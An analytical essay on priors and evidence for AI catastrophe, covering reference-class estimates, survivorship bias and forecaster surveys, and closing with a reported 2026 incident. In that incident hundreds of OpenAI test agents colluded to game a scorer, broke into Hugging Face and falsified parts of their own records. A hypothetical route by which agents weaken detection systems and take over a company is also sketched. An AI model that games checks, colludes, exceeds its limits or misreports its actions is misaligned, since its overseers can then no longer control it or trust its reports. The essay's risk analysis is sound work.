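A mayor who has worked out her action threshold still needs a probability to compare with it. For a dam, she can start from the failure records and adjust for what the inspector found. AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems. It has never happened, so anyone who wants a prior has to base it on records of something else, and the number they get depends mainly on which records they choose.

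### Three records to borrow

Some people treat AI catastrophe as a prediction of the end of the world. People have made such predictions for thousands of years, and every one whose date has passed was wrong, so this comparison suggests a prior close to zero. Others compare AI with earlier inventions that looked dangerous, such as nuclear weapons. None of those has wiped us out, but there have been so few that we may have been lucky. Others think of AI as a new and more capable species. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a much higher prior.

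AI fits all three descriptions, just as a thirty-year-old timber dam belongs to three classes of dam. Engineers can use past dam failures to check which class predicts failure best, but nobody can do the same for AI because there have been no AI catastrophes.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to build a prior for AI catastrophe from reference classes. He considered superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work better than people can. He gathered dozens of figures in five classes and worked out the chance of human extinction each would suggest for the first fifty years of such AI.

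| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species displacing others | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Deaths caused by AI systems so far, extrapolated | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

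His prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His averages run from about 0.03% to about 4%, depending on the kind of average. The lower one is a geometric mean, which a few very small figures can pull down far. Someone unsure which class is right should use the ordinary mean, about 4%, because a credence is an average over the possibilities, as it was for the coin that might have two tails. But the figures in the table count from the arrival of superhuman AGI, so anyone who thinks it may arrive late or never should put the chance by 2070 lower.

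Much of the spread comes from choices made within a reference class. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven anything to extinction. If he counts only humans, the extinct large animals give a figure of 50%. The figure falls to 6% if he averages over all the great apes, and to 0.1% if he averages over the roughly 450 species of primate. The fossil evidence is the same in each case, so the answer depends on whether AGI will resemble humans or a typical clever primate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. But AGI might surpass us by more than we surpass other animals. Unlike the mammoths, which had no influence over what humans were like, people will design AGI.

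The figures for inventions come from a formula. Freitas-Groff starts from a prior with an average of 50%, and after n threatening inventions and no extinction, his estimate falls to

0.5 / (n + 1).

He counts nine kinds of threatening invention, which gives a starting probability of 5%. Counting individual inventions instead gives about eighty, and the estimate falls to 0.6%. He regards these figures as upper limits because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived. But the record of inventions alone can't rule out much higher figures. If each of the nine kinds had carried a 40% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

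Freitas-Groff puts little trust in a starting probability based on deaths from AI systems so far. His database held at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of the curves he fitted to them passed a statistical test. He gives more weight to the figures for known extinction threats, although he thinks they are probably too low for AGI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and an AGI, unlike an asteroid, could seek out survivors.

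He concludes that the risk from AGI is not a Pascal's mugging. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10^16, and the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, 1 in 10,000, is a trillion times higher. Even at that probability, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 800,000. Someone who doubted the exercise, and thought there was only a 1% chance that the species class was relevant and that the other classes showed no risk at all, would still get a prior of about 1 in 1,500. Most of the classes also don't support the view that doom is more likely than not.

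A sceptic could object that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that laying them out shows which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. This is modestly useful. For example, someone with a prior of 30% is probably thinking of what happened to mammoths when humans arrived, and we can then ask whether the arrival of AI is similar enough.

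He also estimated how much of the resources now available to humans AGI would come to control, and got results from 5% to 60%. For this estimate he included a class for governments and companies, which are in some ways more capable than any one person. These figures are a poor measure of catastrophe, since a company can control a great deal without anybody losing their future, and AGI might use what it controls for our benefit. He suggests that the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is somewhere between his two ranges.

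### Why nobody records a correct prediction of extinction

Freitas-Groff left out the reference class that sceptics mention most often, failed predictions of the end of the world. This class is flawed because nobody would be left to count a prediction that came true, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the world had been.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Suppose that humanity has faced 50 threats, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving them all is about 0.5%, so our survival looks like strong evidence that the threats were less dangerous than that. One side replies that survivors always find that they survived, so their survival is no evidence of how dangerous the threats were. John Leslie answered with the story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed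 anything else, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. However, he knew that he existed before the shots, while most of us were born after the threats had passed. This dispute is close to the one over the doomsday argument, and both remain unsettled.

The effect is weaker for recent dangers. As Freitas-Groff notes, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have not existed long enough for it to distort their record much. Smaller disasters also leave witnesses. If threats capable of killing everyone were common, we would expect the record to include many events that killed a tenth or a third of humanity, but it includes very few.

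Predictions of smaller disasters can be checked too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and if he had been right, billions of people would have survived to confirm it. Mistakes like his show that a well-informed scientist with a plausible argument can badly overestimate a danger. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody has a full list of such warnings, including the ones that came true.

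If somebody announces the end of the world every year, whether or not it is near, this year's announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave your credence unchanged. The many failed prophecies are therefore a good reason to ignore the bare fact that people are predicting doom. They are a much weaker reason to lower a prior that came from inventions or species, and they are little evidence against an argument that doesn't resemble the prophets' arguments. An engineer who predicts catastrophe after watching a system disobey its operators may be wrong, but it is hardly evidence of this that another man wrongly thought he had found the date of Judgement Day in the Bible.

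### Are 5% and 95% equally confident?

According to an argument leogao saw in a tweet, a 5% credence in doom is as extreme as a 95% one. This argument is meant to avoid relying on reference classes. If it succeeds, people who doubt doom have the same burden of proof as people who believe in it.

Someone who puts catastrophe at 5% is 95% confident of survival, but the conclusion follows only if both people should have started at 50%. The table gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to move someone from each of four priors to each credence.

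| Prior for doom | Evidence needed to reach 5% | Evidence needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 to 1 in favour of doom | 1,881 to 1 in favour |
| 10% | 2 to 1 against | 171 to 1 in favour |
| 50% | 19 to 1 against | 19 to 1 in favour |
| 90% | 171 to 1 against | 2 to 1 in favour |

If the prior probability of AI catastrophe is 50%, a person who puts it at 5% and a person who puts it at 95% need equally strong evidence. If the prior is 1%, the person at 5% has already raised their estimate, and the person at 95% needs evidence hundreds of times as strong. Similarly, an engineer who is only 95% sure that an ordinary dam will stand until next year is much too worried, not overconfident, because ordinary dams rarely fail.

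Starting at 50% is no more neutral than starting from a reference class, because the number depends on how we list the possible outcomes. If we list only doom and survival and split the probability evenly, catastrophe gets 50%. It also gets 50% if we list two kinds of catastrophe, such as extinction and permanent loss of control, and two kinds of survival, such as a future shared with capable AI and one in which nobody builds it. But if we list one kind of catastrophe and three kinds of survival, it gets 25%.

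The argument is right that a doubter can't avoid giving reasons by pointing out that the other person made the claim. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 is very confident of survival and needs a reason for that confidence. For the dam, the reason is a record of millions of dam-years, while for AI it would have to come from one of the reference classes or from an argument that particular steps towards disaster won't happen.

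leogao's complaint that the argument fails to persuade is about listeners. It would be just as true of a perfectly sound argument. Someone could accept leogao's advice never to say this to a stranger and still think the reasoning valid, or reject the reasoning while finding that it works very well at parties.

The argument also distracts the two people from a practical point they may agree on. A precaution with an action threshold of 1% is worth taking whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 95%.

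### Thorstad's case for a very low prior

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who warn of extinction have not justified even the smaller of those numbers. In his 2023 essay *Epistemics*, he wrote that it isn't enough to show that such claims are physically possible, or that a few considerations favour them. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that, before we look at the evidence, it is not very plausible that AI poses a significant near-term risk of extinction that people can do something about. He also argues that nobody has produced enough evidence to overcome this initial implausibility, so our probability should start low and stay low.

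Thorstad complains that his opponents often answer neither part. They say that the claim deserves some modest probability, perhaps 1%, and that this is enough when so much is at stake. He calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that anyone can use it. He invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be dreadful, but its badness is no reason to give it a probability of 1%, and he would happily put it below 10^−100.

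He adds that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities. If a thousand of them are incompatible with one another, at most a hundred can have a probability of 1%, because the total can't exceed 100%. A number like 1% therefore needs an argument and can't be the default.

This is correct, and it counts against a common habit in discussions of AI. But how much it lowers the prior for AI catastrophe depends on how specific that claim is. The time of carols is a single detailed story. "AI systems will cause human extinction this century" covers every story in which they do, whatever the method or motive, just as "this dam will fail" covers every place where it might crack. We can also use species and inventions as reference classes to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe roughly, while nobody has a reference class for compulsory carols. Thorstad would need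 a separate argument to lower that probability from Freitas-Groff's range to anything like 10^−15.

His argument is stronger against another claim he discusses, the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now and will soon become very low. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction usually need this hypothesis, and that without it, a high estimate of the risk weakens their case.

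The reason is simple if the risk is the same in every century. Call it r. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected number of further centuries we survive is four. Lowering the risk in this century by one percentage point, with later risks unchanged, would add 0.01/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. That is a twentieth of a century if r is 20%, and a whole century if r is 1%. The more dangerous the world is, the less we gain by surviving this danger, because another will soon follow.

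Preventing extinction has enormous value only if the risk then falls a long way and stays low. According to Thorstad, the strongest versions of the argument assume that the risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give these assumptions a joint probability near 1%, or even near 10^−5.

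None of that is relevant to how likely AI is to kill us this century. A person could agree with Thorstad about the million years and still put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%.

### Chappell's replies

Thorstad was answering, among others, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose essay "Rule High Stakes In, Not Out" he quotes. Chappell argued that showing the stakes are probably low doesn't show that the expected stakes are low. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless an equally likely possibility in the opposite direction cancels it out.

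Thorstad's own model illustrates this. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk is 20% in every century, and leave a 1% chance that it will fall to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one. The expected future is four centuries if the risk stays at 20%, and 8,000 centuries if it falls. Your overall expectation is about 84 centuries, nearly all of it from the possibility you gave a 1% chance. Even if you gave that possibility only a 1 in 2,000 chance, it would contribute about as much as the other one.

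Chappell noticed that Thorstad's paper based its conclusion on the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". He thinks this is a mistake, since a claim can be "probably false" and still deserve a credence of 30%. In a later essay, Thorstad in effect supplied the missing step by saying that the credence should be tiny. One reader of the exchange suggested that Thorstad understands expected value and that the two disagree about how low the credence should be. The reader would side with Chappell if Thorstad meant a figure below about 1 in 10,000.

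Chappell also protested that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, that his 1% was an illustration, and that he had not tried to convince anyone who thinks the right figure is negligible. As for the carols, he had already allowed for possibilities that cancel out, and he finds these far less credible than the time of perils.

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad wants longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, to argue for any probability above a trivial one. Chappell replies that people can reasonably differ about what is plausible beforehand, and that Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default. Both are partly right. Nobody can set the default for everyone, but a claim with more parts starts with a lower probability whatever priors one holds, and Thorstad lists at least four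 parts for the time of perils hypothesis.

In *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell spreads his credence over several starting points because he doesn't know which to rely on. They are humanity's record of survival, the views of experts, the arguments about each danger, and what happened to earlier human-like species when cleverer ones came along. A probability of existential catastrophe this century anywhere from about 0.1% to 5% seems reasonable to him, and he leans towards 1%, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". They cover every existential danger, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so his figure for AI alone must be lower.

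Suppose you spread your credence this way, giving half to a method that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, 30% to one that gives 0.5%, and 20% to one that gives 5%. Your overall probability is about 1.2%, and most of that comes from the most pessimistic method. This makes it hard to persuade you that the probability is close to zero. The result also depends heavily on which pessimistic methods you include and how much you trust them, and Chappell's approach gives no rule for choosing either.

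In the same essay he offers two ways a dangerous century could lead to safe ones. People might spread across the stars until no single disaster could reach them all, or well-designed AI might become much better at preventing disasters than anyone is at causing them. He considers both speculative. Thorstad has called the second idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", a reaction Chappell attributes to a failure of imagination.

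Thorstad's best reply to the gambit is that each time someone defends a doubtful premise by giving it a 1% probability, the value of their conclusion falls by a factor of 100. He quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who calculated that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth 10^28 future lives. If that calculation also depended on a dozen independent premises with a probability of 1% each, the reduction would be worth 10,000 lives. With two more such premises, it would be worth one life.

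People who worry about AI for the sake of those alive today hardly need the gambit. They would still have to defend their estimate of the risk, but if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a precaution that cuts it by a tenth would save an expected eight million people.

### Can many things each cost a tenth of the future?

In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a more general reason for starting low. He suggested that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, there would be hardly any value left. So the prior probability that any particular thing has such a large effect should be low.

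This is a counting argument, like the one behind the leverage penalty. Suppose the losses are independent and each removes a tenth of whatever value the others leave. After 21 losses, about 11% of the value remains, and a 22nd would bring it below 10%. So if we are confident that the future keeps at least a tenth of its potential value in expectation, at most 21 developments can be this harmful. If there are a thousand candidates, a randomly chosen one has at most about a 2% chance of being this harmful. If there are only a hundred, the limit is 21%.

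The argument therefore needs a list of candidates, and a longer list gives each candidate a lower prior. Social media and sugar would be on the list of a thousand, but few people would put them among the hundred most likely to ruin the long-term future. AI is on everybody's short list because it might come to make decisions that only people have made until now, and that reason is evidence about AI rather than a count of candidates.

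The assumption that the future keeps a good part of its value is also open to question. Someone who expects humanity to fail in one way or another doesn't accept it, and the argument gives them no reason to. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it assigns a low prior only to an expected loss of 10% of the future's value, which is what a 10% chance of total ruin would produce. A 1% chance of ruin is still compatible with that prior and would justify a great deal of caution.

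### Multiplying the steps

Others get a low number by breaking the argument for catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan ahead and are better than humans at the tasks that bring power (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
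3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth using (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probabilities of the six steps multiply to about 5%, though none is below 40% and four are above 50%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

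Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each, which left him with about a 2% chance overall. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than anybody had supposed, and should have a better than even chance at the fourth. If Silver had given 50% for the first hurdle and 80% for each of the rest, his answer would have been 16%. One surprising result doesn't show that 2% was wrong, but it could easily have been wrong because it depended so heavily on the chances given for the later hurdles.

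Each of Carlsmith's steps is conditional on the earlier ones, so he avoids the mistake in principle, but avoiding it in practice is still hard. To give step 5 a fair probability, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage that people failed to prevent, and then ask what those people would do next.

The list also describes only one route to catastrophe. People might use AI to seize power for themselves, or hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Suppose there are three other routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe if people build such systems. If all four routes are independent after that first step, the total would be about 14%, up from Carlsmith's 5%. They probably aren't independent, since a world that handles one of these dangers well is likely to handle the others well too,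 which would make the total somewhat lower.

Saying that there are many routes to catastrophe is not enough, though. Thorstad's carols example applies here too, because anyone can name another route, and each needs a reason to take it seriously. Survival also takes several steps. If five safeguards all have to hold and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, our chance of survival is only 33%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into steps. A fair estimate needs one list of what has to go wrong and another of what has to go right. If the two give very different answers, at least one of them is missing something.

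### What forecasters have said

Many people skip these arguments and ask the experts. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Thorstad cites this figure along with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in roughly the same period. Ord put the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, more than half of the total. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are more worried about them than most, for the reason Trammell gave.

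The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events over short periods, and 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. They spent months forecasting and arguing in teams. For extinction, they estimated the probability that the number of living humans would fall below 5,000.

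In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It put its main question to about half of them, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
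| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |

The people who gave these answers several years ago had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. All of the extinction figures fall within Freitas-Groff's range. This is weak support for it, because a range as wide as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 would include most estimates.

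The survey also gives a reason not to read much into small differences. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about disaster caused by people's inability to control AI. Such a disaster can't be more probable than an AI disaster of any kind, but the median answer was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question. Different researchers answered the two questions, and most had probably never worked out a figure before.

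The gap between 0.38% and 3% is harder to attribute to careless answers, because the tournament's participants had months to discuss it and paid attention to one another's reasons. Even so, neither group changed the other's estimates much. In a 2023 follow-up, the Institute had 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, study and debate the question for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The sceptics generally thought that the world changes slowly and that a claim of such rapid change needed very strong evidence. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes from AI, the sceptics' median rose to 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

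## How far recent evidence and interested sources should move that probability

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that plans and uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents away from the internet and from one another. The people who estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in 2022 and 2023 had seen nothing like this, so they might now want to revise their figures. But much of what we know about the break-in comes from people who stand to gain or lose depending on how alarming it sounds.

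### Who gains from warnings and who gains from dismissing them

AI companies can profit from fear of their own products, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and frightened politicians may pass rules that hurt competitors. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column about reactions to the break-in, reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has lobbied for restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI has reportedly lobbied against Chinese ones.

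Anthropic also mentioned "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, according to Mint's opinion column *AI race*. The warning is poor marketing, but it is also a weak admission, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders can't sue them later for leaving one out.

The same companies also have reasons to play down the danger, because they need customers and strict rules would slow them down. Nvidia has an even simpler reason, since it sells the chips that AI systems run on. Shortly after the break-in, it launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face, which also joined, complained that the leading American models had such strict limits on cybersecurity work that it had to defend itself with Chinese ones, and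 this may be a good argument even though it comes from an interested party.

Governments can use warnings to justify restricting a rival country's technology, and dismissals to justify leaving their own companies alone. Safety organisations raise money more easily when people are worried. Their critics have career interests too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", wrote that their essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done, and they are expanding it into a book. The columnist at Platformer, who thinks people are too complacent, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

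People on every side have interests at stake, so we should discount nearly everybody's unsupported word. Doing so leaves the probability of catastrophe about where it was, and to move it we need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

### Was it marketing?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *23rd July 2026*, linked to a commentary whose title gave two possible explanations for the break-in, a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A stunt is very unlikely, because OpenAI would have had to commit a crime against a business partner and hope that the police would excuse it. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who or what was responsible.

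A better version of the charge is that OpenAI benefited from describing a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complains that journalists accepted the industry's story when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. This is a fair warning about how the incident was described, and a reason to look at what the agents did and ignore how impressive the company made it sound.

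OpenAI interrupted its own work several times, a sacrifice we would not expect if its warnings were only marketing. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

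A company that cared only about money might have done the same. Two weeks without training cost little if the engineers needed that time to repair their security anyway. Lawsuits over a model that breaks into a customer's network could cost more than cancelling a launch. OpenAI also had something else to sell. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models less than two months after the break-in became public.

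The shelving is still evidence that the company was worried. Suppose that a company bluffing about danger would shelve a nearly finished model 10% of the time, and a sincerely worried one 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a credence of 50% in the company's sincerity to 80%. But managers can be sincerely worried about lawsuits and further break-ins without expecting the end of humanity. OpenAI would probably have shelved the model whether AI is heading for catastrophe or is an ordinary product with a serious fault, like a car recalled for faulty brakes. The decision should therefore hardly change our credence in catastrophe, and the test results that led to it are better evidence.

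### A fear that was already there

People might also spread warnings for reasons other than money. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, suggests that some people carry an old, unacknowledged fear, perhaps of death or from early childhood, and attach it to whatever plausible danger is at hand. The author's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air and a population collapse, and they reacted to each new prediction with "Yep. This again." The post argues that when frightened people meet, they confirm one another's fear without relieving it, so the story has to keep getting worse. The author thinks AI poses a real problem, but that this process may be distorting how people see it. The post proposes that people stop and reconsider their focus on doom if things in January 2028 feel basically as they did in 2025.

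The author admits that the theory is hard to test and that anyone confident about the danger can reasonably ignore the theory for now. If it is right, the number of terrified people is poor evidence of danger, because they would be terrified whether or not the danger was real. This is a special case of selection for spreading. It doesn't affect evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's fear, such as a log of what an agent did. Fear can also lead people to dismiss a danger. Platformer's columnist thinks many people look for reasons to ignore AI because its implications are so unpleasant to think about.

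The first person to reply objected to the date, saying that most people they knew who expected powerful AI soon thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so few expected anything terrible by 2028. Another participant said that "doom" and "fizzle" would look much the same for the next few years. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it will come before 2028 if it comes at all. If everybody is still alive in January 2028, your estimate should fall only to about 18%.

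The author replied to that participant, who predicted a breakthrough but wouldn't describe it in case somebody built it. The author treated the prediction as a "maybe" and mostly ignored it, because an honest report of an argument too dangerous to explain looks exactly like an idea that spreads by frightening people. That seems right for a warning without evidence, but the break-in at Hugging Face left a great deal of evidence.

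### What the investigators found

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the attack. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon found a way to work out the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators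 could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

Only a small minority of the agents took part, but most of the others may never have found the messages. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

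In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record to show a different action from the one it took. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger, better-hidden ones. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer and didn't mention fooling people, although people were reading the same records.

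Higgins is right that better restrictions would have stopped the attack. But the 90% figure is evidence about what the agents did once they had the opportunity, which better restrictions would not have changed.

This was a real but limited outside check. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. METR therefore had an interest in not embarrassing OpenAI, which would tend to make its report milder,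 as well as an interest in alarming people.

The agreed questions left out some of those that matter most for the risk of catastrophe, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour, though OpenAI asked to add one about whether the test itself had contributed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation on very restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access American investigators get after a plane crash.

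### The ordinary-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) applies this view to the break-in. Safety researchers had mostly blamed poor alignment, meaning that training had not given the agents the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor call the incidents "primarily a security story" and put more weight on control, meaning measures outside the model, such as limiting what it can reach. Known methods would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had not used them. They think it is a mistake to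 treat any rogue agent as a potential catastrophe, and that people should work out which specific harms an agent could do, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, and build defences against each one.

They also find it somewhat reassuring that the agents were bad at hiding their traces, did little serious harm, and provoked a fierce public reaction. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people will have many such failures to learn from. Silicon Prairies makes the same point with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control in 1988 and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm shocked governments and companies into preparing for deliberate attacks.

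Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. But they resist drastic government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harms that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. In the terms used earlier, a drastic response has a high action threshold, but that is no reason to think the harms less likely.

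Other critics of doom predictions emphasise how often AI agents still fail. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks that the gap between agents' capabilities and their reliability protects us from a takeover for now, though he doesn't expect the gap to last.

The main doubt about the ordinary-technology view is whether control can keep up. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. The falsified transcripts make that doubt more pressing, because people can't control an agent without knowing what it did. Control also works only if companies use it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during testing, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at skills such as hacking.

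### Working out the update

How far the break-in should move the probability depends on how likely something like it was on each view. Suppose that if AI is heading for catastrophe, there was a 60% chance that by now we would have seen a large group of agents knowingly break their limits together. The figure isn't higher because dangerous systems might behave well until it was too late to stop them. Suppose the chance was 20% if AI is an ordinary technology with serious security failures. The likelihood ratio is then 3. For simplicity, the table treats these two views as the only possibilities and varies the 20% figure.

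| Chance of such an incident if AI is an ordinary technology | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 1% becomes | A credence of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 3 | 3% | 43% |
| 10% | 6 | 6% | 60% |

One could argue for moving the ratio in either direction. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. If people who didn't believe in catastrophe expected it too, the ratio should be close to 1. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor trusted companies to take precautions, so the incident was less likely under their view then than under their revised view. A theory shouldn't get full credit for a prediction that its supporters added afterwards. Someone who had always thought AI companies were careless can fairly use the higher probability from the revised view.

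In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, argues in a personal capacity for a large update. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, perhaps to steal answers, but found hundreds working together. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, she says, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until they controlled the company's research.

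Her surprise is evidence that the incident was worse than an informed person expected. It favours catastrophe only to the extent that the incident would have been even more surprising if AI were ordinary. Being halfway along a path doesn't make arrival 50% likely, because the later steps may be much harder. A commenter on her post suggested more simply that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This explains much of their behaviour, but less of why some agents gave up their own chances to help others. It is also not very comforting, since many arguments for catastrophe begin with systems that pursue a task too hard.

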